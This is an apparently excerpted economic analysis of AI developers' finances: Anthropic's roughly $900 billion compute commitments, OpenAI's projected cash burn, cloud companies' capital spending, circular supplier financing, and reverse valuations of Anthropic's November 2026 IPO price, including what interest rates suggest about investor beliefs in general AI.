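A cautious developer could have ordered half as much compute, spending $90 billion for enough to serve $150 billion of sales. It would make a profit of $20 billion whether demand turned out high or low. If average profit is all that matters, the large order is better only if the chance of reaching $300 billion of sales is above 60 percent. Fear of bankruptcy raises that threshold, and fear of losing customers to a rival with more compute lowers it.

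### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's filing of November 2 listed $895.4 billion of commitments, and the next amendment, eight days later, listed $900.9 billion. The yearly averages can be calculated from the schedule in EconoTimes.

| Period | Payments due, $ billions | Average per year, $ billions |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | 70.7 | 71 |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | 380.9 | 117 |
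| 2031 to 2045 | 449.3 | 30 |

The middle years carry the most risk. If Anthropic's other costs stay at their 2026 rate of about $21 billion a year, it will need roughly $140 billion of annual revenue to cover the payments due between late 2027 and 2030. In the third quarter its revenue ran at $68 billion a year, so it would have to about double its sales. That is demanding, but it doesn't require a "country of geniuses" or any income from Anthropic using its own AI. Anthropic will almost certainly order more capacity, which will raise the target.

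*Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) gives two paths for revenue over the four quarters after September. If revenue keeps growing at the third quarter's rate, it totals $193.6 billion. If growth keeps slowing as sharply as it did between the second and third quarters, revenue totals $81.7 billion and has almost stopped growing by the end.

Even the slow path would not bankrupt Anthropic quickly. The company would fall short by about $10 billion in the first year and about $54 billion a year after that, for a total of about $187 billion by the end of 2030. It had about $212 billion to cover the shortfall, counting its cash in late October and the proceeds of its share sale. This rough estimate treats every payment as a cost in the year it falls due and leaves out debt repayments. It also assumes that sales hold steady for three years, though a developer that had stopped growing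 might well be losing customers. Still, the estimate broadly supports Amodei's statement to Patel that things "would have to go pretty badly" for Anthropic to be in financial trouble.

In the November 2 filing, about $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments, or 24 percent of the total, came under arrangements that a party could terminate or that depended on conditions, such as a supplier finding the money to build. Only $4.3 billion of this was due by September 2027, so canceling would save Anthropic little before then. Some of it also depends on the supplier's circumstances rather than Anthropic's choice. For example, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to Lambda, a company that rents out AI chips, ends if Lambda fails to secure the lease on its building.

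Much of the rest is a firm commitment. Anthropic owes Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). It pays only as the cloud companies deliver that capacity, so a late data center also delays payment.

The SpaceX contract is the most flexible of the large ones because either side can leave with 90 days' notice. However, neither can give notice before January 2027 on one agreement and March 2027 on the other, so the earliest exits are in April and May 2027. Cape Fear Advisors expect Anthropic to drop this capacity first, because it costs up to $3.1 billion a month and Anthropic plans to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity. SpaceX could also choose to leave. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports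 that Musk wrote in May that SpaceX had requested the short term. If chips became scarcer, SpaceX could take its capacity back just when Anthropic would struggle to replace it.

Anthropic tries to reduce the mismatch by offering cheaper tokens to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments they cannot cancel. Its signed future revenue grew from $10.8 billion at the end of June to $13.8 billion at the end of September. At that rate, such contracts will take a long time to cover much of a $900 billion bill.

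Technical progress adds another uncertainty. In a video for investors, which Willison (2026) transcribed, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown described "compute multipliers", discoveries that let the company train an equally good model with fewer chips. With a fourfold multiplier, a model that would have taken 100 units of compute to train takes 25. A developer that has already paid for 100 units can use them all to train a much stronger model. But if customers won't pay more for it, the developer has bought four times as much compute as it needed, while a rival that waited can order less.

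### The quarter when Anthropic had too little

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had the opposite problem, which Amodei had already discussed with Patel. On his account, a developer makes a profit when it has underestimated demand. In his simplified example, a developer spends $100 billion a year on compute. It uses half for training and half to serve customers, who pay $150 billion, so it makes $50 billion. If customers want only $90 billion of service, serving them takes $30 billion of the compute, training gets the other $70 billion, and the company loses $10 billion. If they want $210 billion, training gets only $30 billion and profit rises to $110 billion.

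Anthropic evidently underestimated demand, since it had to buy $5.0 billion of expensive short-term compute. Yet it went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. Amodei's example assumes a fixed supply of compute, so a surge of customers takes chips away from research, but Anthropic bought more compute instead. Its spending on compute rose 77 percent while revenue rose 47 percent, which raised compute from 48 to 58 percent of revenue.

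Along with the short-term compute, $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations to charity contributed to the loss, according to the filing that Rijo quotes. Without those charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. It did not disclose how much extra it paid for the short-term capacity. If the price was 50 percent above that of a long contract, the premium was about $1.7 billion for the quarter, roughly a tenth of revenue.

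That premium for ordering cautiously seems well worth paying, because a developer with too little capacity loses some profit for a few months, while one with far too much may owe rent for years. But fixing costs in advance helps a great deal when sales grow quickly. Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on compute in the first half of 2025 and 55 percent of it a year later, as Zinner (2026) reports in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, because revenue grew faster than the cost of the capacity it had ordered. If sales fell, the percentage would rise again.

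### OpenAI's planned deficit

Amodei told Patel that he had the impression some other companies "have not written down the spreadsheet". He didn't name them, but OpenAI, at least, had financial projections by September 2026, when the Financial Times reported on a presentation for investors. OpenAI expected negative free cash flow of $278 billion from 2026 to 2030, and spending of about $856 billion on computing and infrastructure over the same period (Shilov, 2026, *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*).

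OpenAI's forecast of this deficit assumes that its sales go well. *OpenAI算了笔惊人的账* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial news service 财联社, gives the forecast revenue as $36 billion in 2026, rising to $350 billion in 2030, for a total of about $840 billion over the five years. Compute alone would therefore cost slightly more than all of that revenue. The deficit allows for roughly $260 billion of other spending.

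If revenue stayed at $36 billion in 2027 and then followed the planned path one year late, OpenAI's total revenue through 2030 would be $314 billion lower, because it would have a second $36 billion year instead of the $350 billion year planned for 2030. If spending did not change, the deficit would more than double, to $592 billion. OpenAI could cut some of its spending, since it would need fewer chips to serve fewer sales, but only as far as its contracts allow.

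The $122 billion that OpenAI raised in March 2026 would last until 2028 on the company's forecast. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, according to The Information, as cited in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026). If the five-year total still holds, it will burn another $233 billion over the following four years, or about $58 billion a year. OpenAI must therefore raise money several more times before investors can see whether the plan has worked.

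One source of financing is the stock market. OpenAI filed confidential papers for a share sale in June and then postponed it. The official reason was public concern about the risks of fast-moving AI, but 财联社 reports that, according to some investors, management feared the public market would not accept a company with such large losses. Anthropic would run a large deficit only if its growth stalled, whereas OpenAI plans to run one even if its revenue grows nearly tenfold. It is therefore much safer to assume that Anthropic can finance the wait for revenue than that OpenAI can.

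### The cloud companies' bet

Cloud companies can profit even if the developers renting their chips fail, because they can rent the same chips to somebody else. Say a cloud company spends $50 billion on a data center whose chips last five years, and renting it to a developer brings in $15 billion a year after running costs. Over five years the cloud company collects $75 billion and makes $25 billion before interest. If the developer fails after two years and new tenants bring in half as much per year, the cloud company still collects $52.5 billion, slightly more than it spent. But if the whole industry has overbuilt and new tenants bring in only a fifth of what the developer did, it collects $39 billion and loses $11 billion.

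The cloud companies are betting on total demand for computing, while a developer is betting that customers will choose its model. Even a price war among developers could help the cloud companies if cheaper tokens led people to use many more of them, and open-weight models need chips too. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also have large businesses besides AI that can cover losses in a bad year, while OpenAI and Anthropic do not.

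For 2026, Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending, Alphabet (Google's parent) up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's October article *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*. Together that is up to $740 billion, compared with about $410 billion in 2025. The larger figure in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*, an October article in The Next Web, includes Oracle and future commitments, such as leases of up to 30 years. The boom has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, so even these companies now spend more than their businesses bring in.

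The two bets are linked because a few developers account for so much of the demand. Anthropic alone owes at least $276 billion to the three largest cloud companies, and if it could not pay, they would have to find new customers for a large amount of capacity at once. Smaller suppliers are more exposed. One customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided $5.0 billion of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, or 34.5 percent of the total.

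### Suppliers that lend to their customers

Suppliers have also provided much of the money that developers spend with them, an arrangement known as circular financing. Amazon put $8.0 billion into Anthropic through convertible notes between 2023 and 2025. Cape Fear Advisors found in Amazon's accounts that it has also arranged a line of credit for Anthropic, which becomes available in stages as Amazon delivers computing capacity. Amazon is thus Anthropic's investor, lender and supplier, and some of the money it provides may come back to it as cloud revenue.

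Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that the chip company Broadcom's $42 billion of notes cover rent that Anthropic owes for chips. The 9 percent interest is added to the debt, so Anthropic doesn't have to pay it in cash at first. With yearly compounding, $10 billion of such notes would grow to $15.4 billion in five years. This gives Anthropic's revenue time to catch up, but Anthropic will owe the larger amount even if it doesn't. Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets, so its support could shrink if revenue falls short, when Anthropic would need it most.

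Circular financing is legitimate if the final customers pay enough to cover the computing. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was well above its compute bill, so it could have paid for the computing without its suppliers' money. OpenAI is in a weaker position because its adjusted operating loss in the third quarter was larger than its revenue. It needs investors to pay part of its bills, so suppliers that rely on its orders also rely partly on those investors.

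The Bank of England discussed these links in its Financial Stability Report in late November 2026. Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) reported the Bank's warning that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one place more likely to spread. If one large developer missed its payments, a cloud company could lose revenue just as its shares in the developer lost value, and the lenders behind its data centers could take losses at the same time.

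Developers can also be hurt when their suppliers have trouble borrowing. Anthropic warns that some suppliers need outside financing to buy chips, and that without it, capacity "may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered". Musk wrote in October that debt markets had almost entirely closed to companies without substantial revenue outside AI data centers. He had an interest in saying so, since SpaceX competes with those companies for tenants. But if he is even partly right, a developer with plenty of customers could lose capacity it had ordered years ahead because its supplier could not get a loan.

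## What share prices assume about future income

A developer that cannot pay for its compute out of sales has to raise money from investors, who want future income in return. A reverse valuation starts from a company's price and solves for the income that would justify it. Suppose a shop costs $1 million, its sales never grow and its buyers want a 10 percent annual return. The shop must produce $100,000 in cash every year. If it keeps 20 cents of each dollar of sales, it needs annual sales of $500,000. If the buyers want 15 percent, it needs $750,000. The calculation doesn't show whether the shop will reach those sales or whether the buyers expect it to.

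### Peterson's formula

The sum is harder for AI developers, because they are growing quickly and may lose cash for years. Peterson sets the price of a developer's business equal to today's value of all its future cash:

*λP* = Σ *Rₜmₜ*/(1 + *r*)ᵗ + *q* × *R*₁₀*m*₁₀(1 + *g*)/((*r* − *g*)(1 + *r*)¹⁰)

The sum Σ covers years 1 to 10, and the last term covers everything after that. Peterson looked for the year-ten revenue, *R*₁₀, that makes the two sides equal.

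| Symbol | Meaning | Demanding case | Easier case |
|---|---|---|---|
| *P* | Price of the whole company | OpenAI $852 billion, Anthropic $965 billion | The same |
| *λ* | Fraction of the price that pays for the operating business | 1 | 1 |
| *R*₀ | Annualized sales at the start | OpenAI $24 billion, Anthropic $47 billion | The same |
| *Rₜ* | Revenue in year *t*, growing by the same percentage every year | Solved for | Solved for |
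| *mₜ* | Share of revenue left as free cash flow in year *t* | Rises evenly from −10% to 25% | Rises evenly from −10% to 40% |
| *r* | Yearly return that investors want (the discount rate) | 15% | 10% |
| *g* | Yearly growth after year ten | 2% | 2% |
| *q* | Fraction of the value beyond year ten that counts | 1 | 1 |

The share prices come from OpenAI's funding round in March 2026 and Anthropic's in May. Peterson took only these prices and the starting sales from the companies, and chose the other inputs himself. His 40 percent cash margin is generous. ServiceNow, a successful business software company, kept 34.5 percent of its revenue in fiscal 2025, and Anthropic now spends 57 percent of its revenue on compute alone.

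In the demanding case, OpenAI needs $1.32 trillion of revenue in year ten and Anthropic needs $1.47 trillion, or $2.79 trillion together. In the easier case, OpenAI needs $347 billion and Anthropic needs $386 billion, or $733 billion together.

### Why most of the value lies beyond year ten

In Anthropic's demanding case, about 74 percent of the $965 billion price comes from cash expected after the tenth year. Revenue of $1.47 trillion in year ten leaves $367 billion of free cash flow. If that cash then grows 2 percent a year forever, an investor who wants a 15 percent annual return would pay 1.02/0.13, or about 7.8, times the year's cash in year ten, which is $2.88 trillion. At 15 percent a year, a dollar received in ten years is worth about 25 cents today, so the $2.88 trillion is worth about $712 billion now.

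The first ten years account for the other $253 billion, of which the first five add only about $9 billion. Anthropic burns cash in the first two years of this path, and its margin and revenue stay small for several years after that.

So the price depends mostly on Anthropic still being a leading AI company in the late 2030s and beyond. Changes that affect those years greatly alter the required revenue.

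| Change from the demanding case | OpenAI, year-ten revenue | Anthropic, year-ten revenue |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.32 trillion | $1.47 trillion |
| Investors want 10% instead of 15% | $0.57 trillion | $0.64 trillion |
| Cash margin reaches 40% instead of 25% | $0.80 trillion | $0.88 trillion |
| Five years of negative cash flow, then one at zero | $1.44 trillion | $1.63 trillion |
| Value beyond year ten counts only half | $2.17 trillion | $2.39 trillion |
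| Only 75% of the price pays for the business | $0.98 trillion | $1.09 trillion |

Of the inputs that the easier case changes, the discount rate affects the requirement most. Doubling starting sales lowers the requirement by only 2 to 3 percent. The deficit that OpenAI has projected through 2030 has a larger effect and would raise its requirement in the demanding case to about $1.63 trillion.

The answer also depends on the ten-year horizon. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) did a similar calculation for Anthropic's May price of $965 billion, but assumed that rapid growth ends in 2030. With a 12 percent return and 3 percent growth after that, Anthropic would need $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue in 2030. This is far below Peterson's $1.47 trillion, but it requires growth of 62 to 73 percent a year for four years, compared with 41 percent a year for ten years in Peterson's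 demanding case. PitchBook's central estimate of Anthropic's value was $550 billion to $875 billion, which is below the May price.

### Whether customers could spend enough

Peterson then asked how much of the world's spending on AI software and services the two companies would need. He used three assumed totals for 2036, which include payments for finished work as well as for access.

| Assumed world spending in 2036 | Share needed, demanding case | Share needed, easier case |
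|---|---|---|
| $2 trillion | 139.5% | 36.6% |
| $5 trillion | 55.8% | 14.7% |
| $10 trillion | 27.9% | 7.3% |

The research firm Gartner forecast $1.04 trillion of such spending in 2026, although its categories differ and may count some money twice. Spending would have to grow about 17 percent a year from that level to reach $5 trillion, or about 25 percent a year to reach $10 trillion.

A required share below 100 percent can still be impossible to achieve. If software companies and consultants kept half of the $5 trillion, all model developers together would receive $2.5 trillion, less than the $2.79 trillion that OpenAI and Anthropic need in the demanding case. In the easier case, the two would need 29 percent of that $2.5 trillion, which looks easily achievable.

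Subscriptions would supply only a small part of the money. Peterson estimates that OpenAI would earn $52.8 billion a year from 200 million paying consumers and 100 million business seats, about four times and eleven times the numbers it reported in February 2026. Metered use would have to supply another $295 billion in the easier case and $1.27 trillion in the demanding one. In practice, most of the growth would have to come from AI agents.

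The main difficulty is sustaining growth beyond the next few years. Peterson calculates that OpenAI's planned data centers could support about $100 billion of annualized revenue by the end of 2028, if builders finish them and each unit of capacity earns what it did in 2025. The demanding path requires only about $72 billion by then. But it also requires revenue to keep growing 49 percent a year until 2036, when OpenAI would have to add more than $400 billion in a single year.

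Peterson concludes that selling access to AI could justify the share prices under demanding but possible conditions. He thinks the figures are stretched enough to suggest that income from discoveries, finished work or stakes in other companies might matter, but says he cannot tell how investors account for it. This is a fair reading of his results, because the prices fit both the easier case, which needs no income from a developer using its own AI, and the demanding case, in which such income could be large.

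### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic priced its shares at $83, and they began trading on November 19, 2026. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reported that this price valued the company at $1.5 trillion. The banks running the sale used their option to buy more shares, which increased its size from $81.3 billion to $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026).

Reports of Anthropic's market value since then look contradictory because some count only existing shares, while others give a fully diluted value, which adds shares that employees and lenders may receive later. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026) cites CNBC as saying that the $1.5 trillion is fully diluted. The next day, Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026) put the company on track for $2 trillion, while Bhuiyan's *Anthropic closes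 first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (2026) gave a value below the offering's, although the shares had risen 17 percent. On December 3, 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高* (2026) reported $1.57 trillion and ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026) reported nearly $2.2 trillion, at almost the same share price. Dividing each value by the share price shows whether it is fully diluted.

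| 2026 | Share price | Reported value | Shares implied, billions | Counts potential shares? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 18, offer price | $83.00 | $1.5 trillion | 18.1 | Yes |
| November 19, opening | $111.50 | $2 trillion | 17.9 | Yes |
| November 19, close | $97.00 | $1.3 trillion | 13.4 | No |
| December 3 | $118.86 | $1.57 trillion | 13.2 | No |
| December 3 | $121.50 | Nearly $2.2 trillion | 18.1 | Yes |

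At the offer price, the shares that already existed were worth about $1.1 trillion. The fully diluted count is better for a reverse valuation because everyone with a right to shares has a claim on the future cash, but the count behind the $1.5 trillion figure may be somewhat too high. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026) found 15.9 billion shares in the filing of November 10, including options and stock units. The larger offering added about 0.3 billion, which would value the company at about $1.35 trillion at $83 a share. The remaining 1.8 billion or so shares in the $1.5 trillion figure may come from convertible notes or shares set aside for future pay. Option holders also have to pay the company for their shares.

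Peterson's paper came out before the listing, but it gives results for Anthropic at valuations of $965 billion and $2 trillion. Linear interpolation between them suggests that a $1.5 trillion valuation would require roughly $2.3 trillion of revenue in the demanding case and $0.6 trillion in the easier one. Solving the formula again with starting sales of $68 billion a year (the third-quarter pace) gives almost the same answers.

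| Anthropic's value | Demanding case: year-ten revenue | Growth a year | Easier case: year-ten revenue | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $965 billion (May round) | $1.47 trillion | 41% | $0.39 trillion | 23% |
| $1.5 trillion (offer price) | $2.29 trillion | 42% | $0.60 trillion | 24% |
| $2.2 trillion (December 3) | $3.40 trillion | 48% | $0.89 trillion | 29% |

The required growth rate barely changed between May and the offer price, because Anthropic's sales had also grown by almost half. But sustaining that rate from a larger base is harder. In the last year of the demanding path at $1.5 trillion, Anthropic would have to add about $680 billion in revenue, roughly what Walmart sells in a year.

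In October, OpenAI was negotiating to raise money at a price of about $1.43 trillion. At that price and Anthropic's offer price, the two companies together would need $4.5 trillion in the demanding case, or 91 percent of a $5 trillion market, and $1.2 trillion in the easier case, or 24 percent. Access sales alone could support the easier case, but the demanding case would leave almost nothing for Google, Microsoft, Chinese developers or anyone who installs the software.

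Some of Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation is cash. It had $131 billion on hand in late October by Mowshowitz's count, and received $91.6 billion from the public offering and $26.0 billion from a private sale to suppliers. If all $249 billion were spare, the business itself would have to be worth only $1.25 trillion, and the required revenue would fall to about $1.9 trillion or $0.5 trillion. But Anthropic has promised much of this money to its compute suppliers, so the requirement is probably closer to the earlier, higher figures.

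### A small chance of a very large income

Investors can arrive at a $1.5 trillion price by weighing more than one possible outcome. Suppose Anthropic would be worth $750 billion today if it only sold access to its AI, and *X* if it also made a fortune by using the AI itself. If the second outcome has probability *p*, then 1.5 = (1 − *p*) × 0.75 + *pX*, in trillions of dollars. With *p* at 10 percent, the first outcome contributes 0.9 × $750 billion, or $675 billion. The second has to contribute the other $825 billion, so *X* is $8.25 trillion.

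| Chance of success | Value of the company if it succeeds | Extra free cash flow needed in year ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $8.25 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| 30% | $3.25 trillion | $0.51 trillion |
| 50% | $2.25 trillion | $0.31 trillion |

The last column assumes that the extra income matters only after year ten, that it then grows 2 percent a year, and that investors want a 10 percent annual return. If they wanted 15 percent, these amounts would be about two and a half times as large. The lower rate suits this example better because investors often ask for 15 percent partly to cover the risk of failure, and the chance of success already accounts for that risk here.

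At a 30 percent chance, Anthropic's own businesses would need to bring in $510 billion a year of cash, on top of what it made from customers. That is two and a half times the yearly revenue of the trading industry, or the cash from 170 medicines that each bring in $3 billion a year. A buyer who relies on the strong thesis has to expect success in many industries, or at least one success much larger than any company has had.

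The example does not show that buyers think this way. The same price fits either a 10 percent chance of $8.25 trillion or a 50 percent chance of $2.25 trillion, and the fortune could just as well come from renting general AI to customers. The starting assumption of $750 billion is also open to dispute. Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at the research company Morningstar, valued the shares at $92, according to Inquisitr. He talked about sustaining growth and managing the cost of running models, which suggests that he based his valuation on the existing business. If he is right, selling access justifies the whole offer price, even if the company earns nothing from using general AI itself.

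Uncertainty about ordinary sales can also raise the price. In Peterson's demanding case, a company with Anthropic's sales that was sure to grow 35 percent a year would be worth about $0.9 trillion. If it instead had an even chance of growing 20 percent or 51 percent, the average growth rate would be almost the same, but the company would be worth $0.3 trillion in the slow case and $2.7 trillion in the fast one, an average of $1.5 trillion. Because growth compounds, the fast case adds more value than the slow case takes away. The economists Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi made this argument about internet shares in a 2006 paper, *Was there a Nasdaq bubble in the late 1990s?* A buyer at $83 may therefore think 42 percent growth unlikely and still consider the price fair.

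### From a price to a belief

Prices in private funding rounds are especially hard to interpret. Investors in these rounds usually buy preferred shares, which may entitle them to get their money back before other shareholders get anything. Suppose a company will turn out to be worth either $19 billion or $1 billion, with equal chances, so it is worth $10 billion on average. An investor whose preferred shares make up a tenth of the company gets $1.9 billion in the good case and the whole $1 billion in the bad case. Those shares are worth $1.45 billion on average, so a headline valuation that applied their price to every share would be $14.5 billion.

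Peterson cites research by Will Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev on this problem and notes that SoftBank bought preferred shares in its $30 billion investment in OpenAI. The problem affects OpenAI's $852 billion valuation more than Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation, because buyers in Anthropic's public offering got common stock, which lacks the protection of preferred shares.

Investors who also sell compute may have accepted a higher price than others would. AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and a subsidiary of the chip maker TSMC bought the $26.0 billion of Anthropic shares in the private sale. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion, Anthropic spends it all on its chips, and the chip maker keeps 70 cents of each dollar of sales. It gets back $7 billion, so the shares need to be worth only $3 billion for it to break even. But the investment adds that $7 billion only if Anthropic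 would not have bought the chips anyway and nobody else wanted them, which is doubtful during a shortage. These companies paid the same $83 a share as the public, who bought more than three times as many shares, so their motives probably did little to raise the offer price.

Optimism is harder to rule out as an explanation for the share price. Anthropic and its existing shareholders sold only about 8.5 percent of the outstanding shares in the offering, so a fairly small group of enthusiastic buyers could set the price for the whole company. Someone who thinks the shares are worth $40 can decline to buy, but can push the price down only by borrowing shares and selling them, which is risky because the price may double before it falls.

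Anthropic's share price has also moved more than the outlook for the 2030s plausibly did. ABC Bourse reports that the shares closed at $97 on the first day, fell below $83 within days and reached $121.50 on December 3. In Peterson's demanding case, the rise from $83 to $121.50 adds about $1.1 trillion to the revenue Anthropic needs in year ten. Some of the buying may have little to do with AI. JPMorgan estimated that funds would buy $12.7 billion of the shares if Anthropic joined the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies, because many funds automatically hold whatever is in it.

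Share prices can also understate investors' confidence in general AI. An investor may be confident that it is coming but doubt that shareholders will get the money, given possible taxes, state control and Anthropic's duties as a public benefit corporation. Suppose an investor gives Anthropic an even chance of becoming worth $20 trillion, and otherwise expects it to be worth $750 billion. If shareholders were certain to be paid, the company would be worth more than $10 trillion to this investor today. If the investor sees only an 11 percent chance that shareholders would be paid after such a success, it is worth about $1.5 trillion. Someone who doubts that general AI is coming but expects good software sales could value the company at the same price.

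Money might also matter less in such a world. If AI made nearly everything cheap, an extra $1,000 would improve a shareholder's life less than it does now, so the shareholder would pay less for it today. OpenAI raised the same problem in an early warning to investors about the role of money after AGI. But someone who fears losing a job to AI has a reason to buy the shares even at a poor expected return, because they would pay off just when wages fell. Such buying would push the price up.

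### What interest rates suggest

Interest rates offer a test that does not depend on which developer wins or how it earns its money. In a standard economic model, the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) is *ρ* + *θx*, where *ρ* is people's impatience, *x* is the growth rate of their consumption, and *θ* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to them as they get richer. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save and good reason to borrow, so lenders can charge more. With *ρ* at 1 percent and *θ* at 1, growth of 2 percent gives a real rate of 3 percent. With the growth of 10 to 20 percent a year that Amodei has talked about, the real rate would be 11 to 21 percent.

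Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish applied this idea in January 2023 in *AGI and the EMH* (EMH is the efficient market hypothesis, the theory that prices reflect public information). They pointed out that fear of extinction would also raise real interest rates, because people save less for a future they don't expect to see. Long-term real rates were low at the time, so they concluded that markets expected neither a great AI boom nor a catastrophe in the following decades.

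This is good evidence that investors in early 2023 did not confidently expect general AI, but it is weak evidence on whether they gave it a smaller chance. Suppose the economy might grow 2 percent a year for ten years and then 15 percent a year for twenty. If everyone were certain of this, the formula would put the 30-year real rate at about 12 percent. If people gave the boom a 10 percent chance and otherwise expected 2 percent growth throughout, the rate would be about 3.3 percent, compared with 3 percent if they expected no boom. At a 50 percent chance, it would be about 5 percent. A belief that general AI might arrive could therefore account for half of Anthropic's price while barely changing long-term interest rates.

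*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, studies how US bond yields changed around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In the standard economic model, this means that investors lowered their forecasts of consumption growth, or came to think that extreme outcomes, good or bad, were less likely. If each release had convinced bond traders that a boom was coming, we would expect yields to have risen. However, there were few major releases, and other news also moves yields over several weeks.

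Research on share prices has mostly looked at the nearer-term effects of AI. Andrea Eisfeldt, Gregor Schubert and Miao Ben Zhang, in *Generative AI and Firm Values* (2023), compared companies by how much of their employees' work a language model could do. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, shares of the more exposed companies outperformed those of the less exposed ones by about 0.4 percentage points a day. Investors apparently expected the companies that use AI to keep some of the gains, as we would expect if developers mainly sell access to their models. But investors were reacting to the chatbots of 2022, so the result is weak evidence about general AI.

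Higher interest rates would also lower AI share prices. If a coming boom led investors to require a return of 15 percent a year instead of 10, the revenue Anthropic would need to justify its May price would rise from $386 billion to $879 billion, even with a 40 percent cash margin. General AI could thus raise a developer's profits and still lower its share price, if the profits came late and interest rates rose first.
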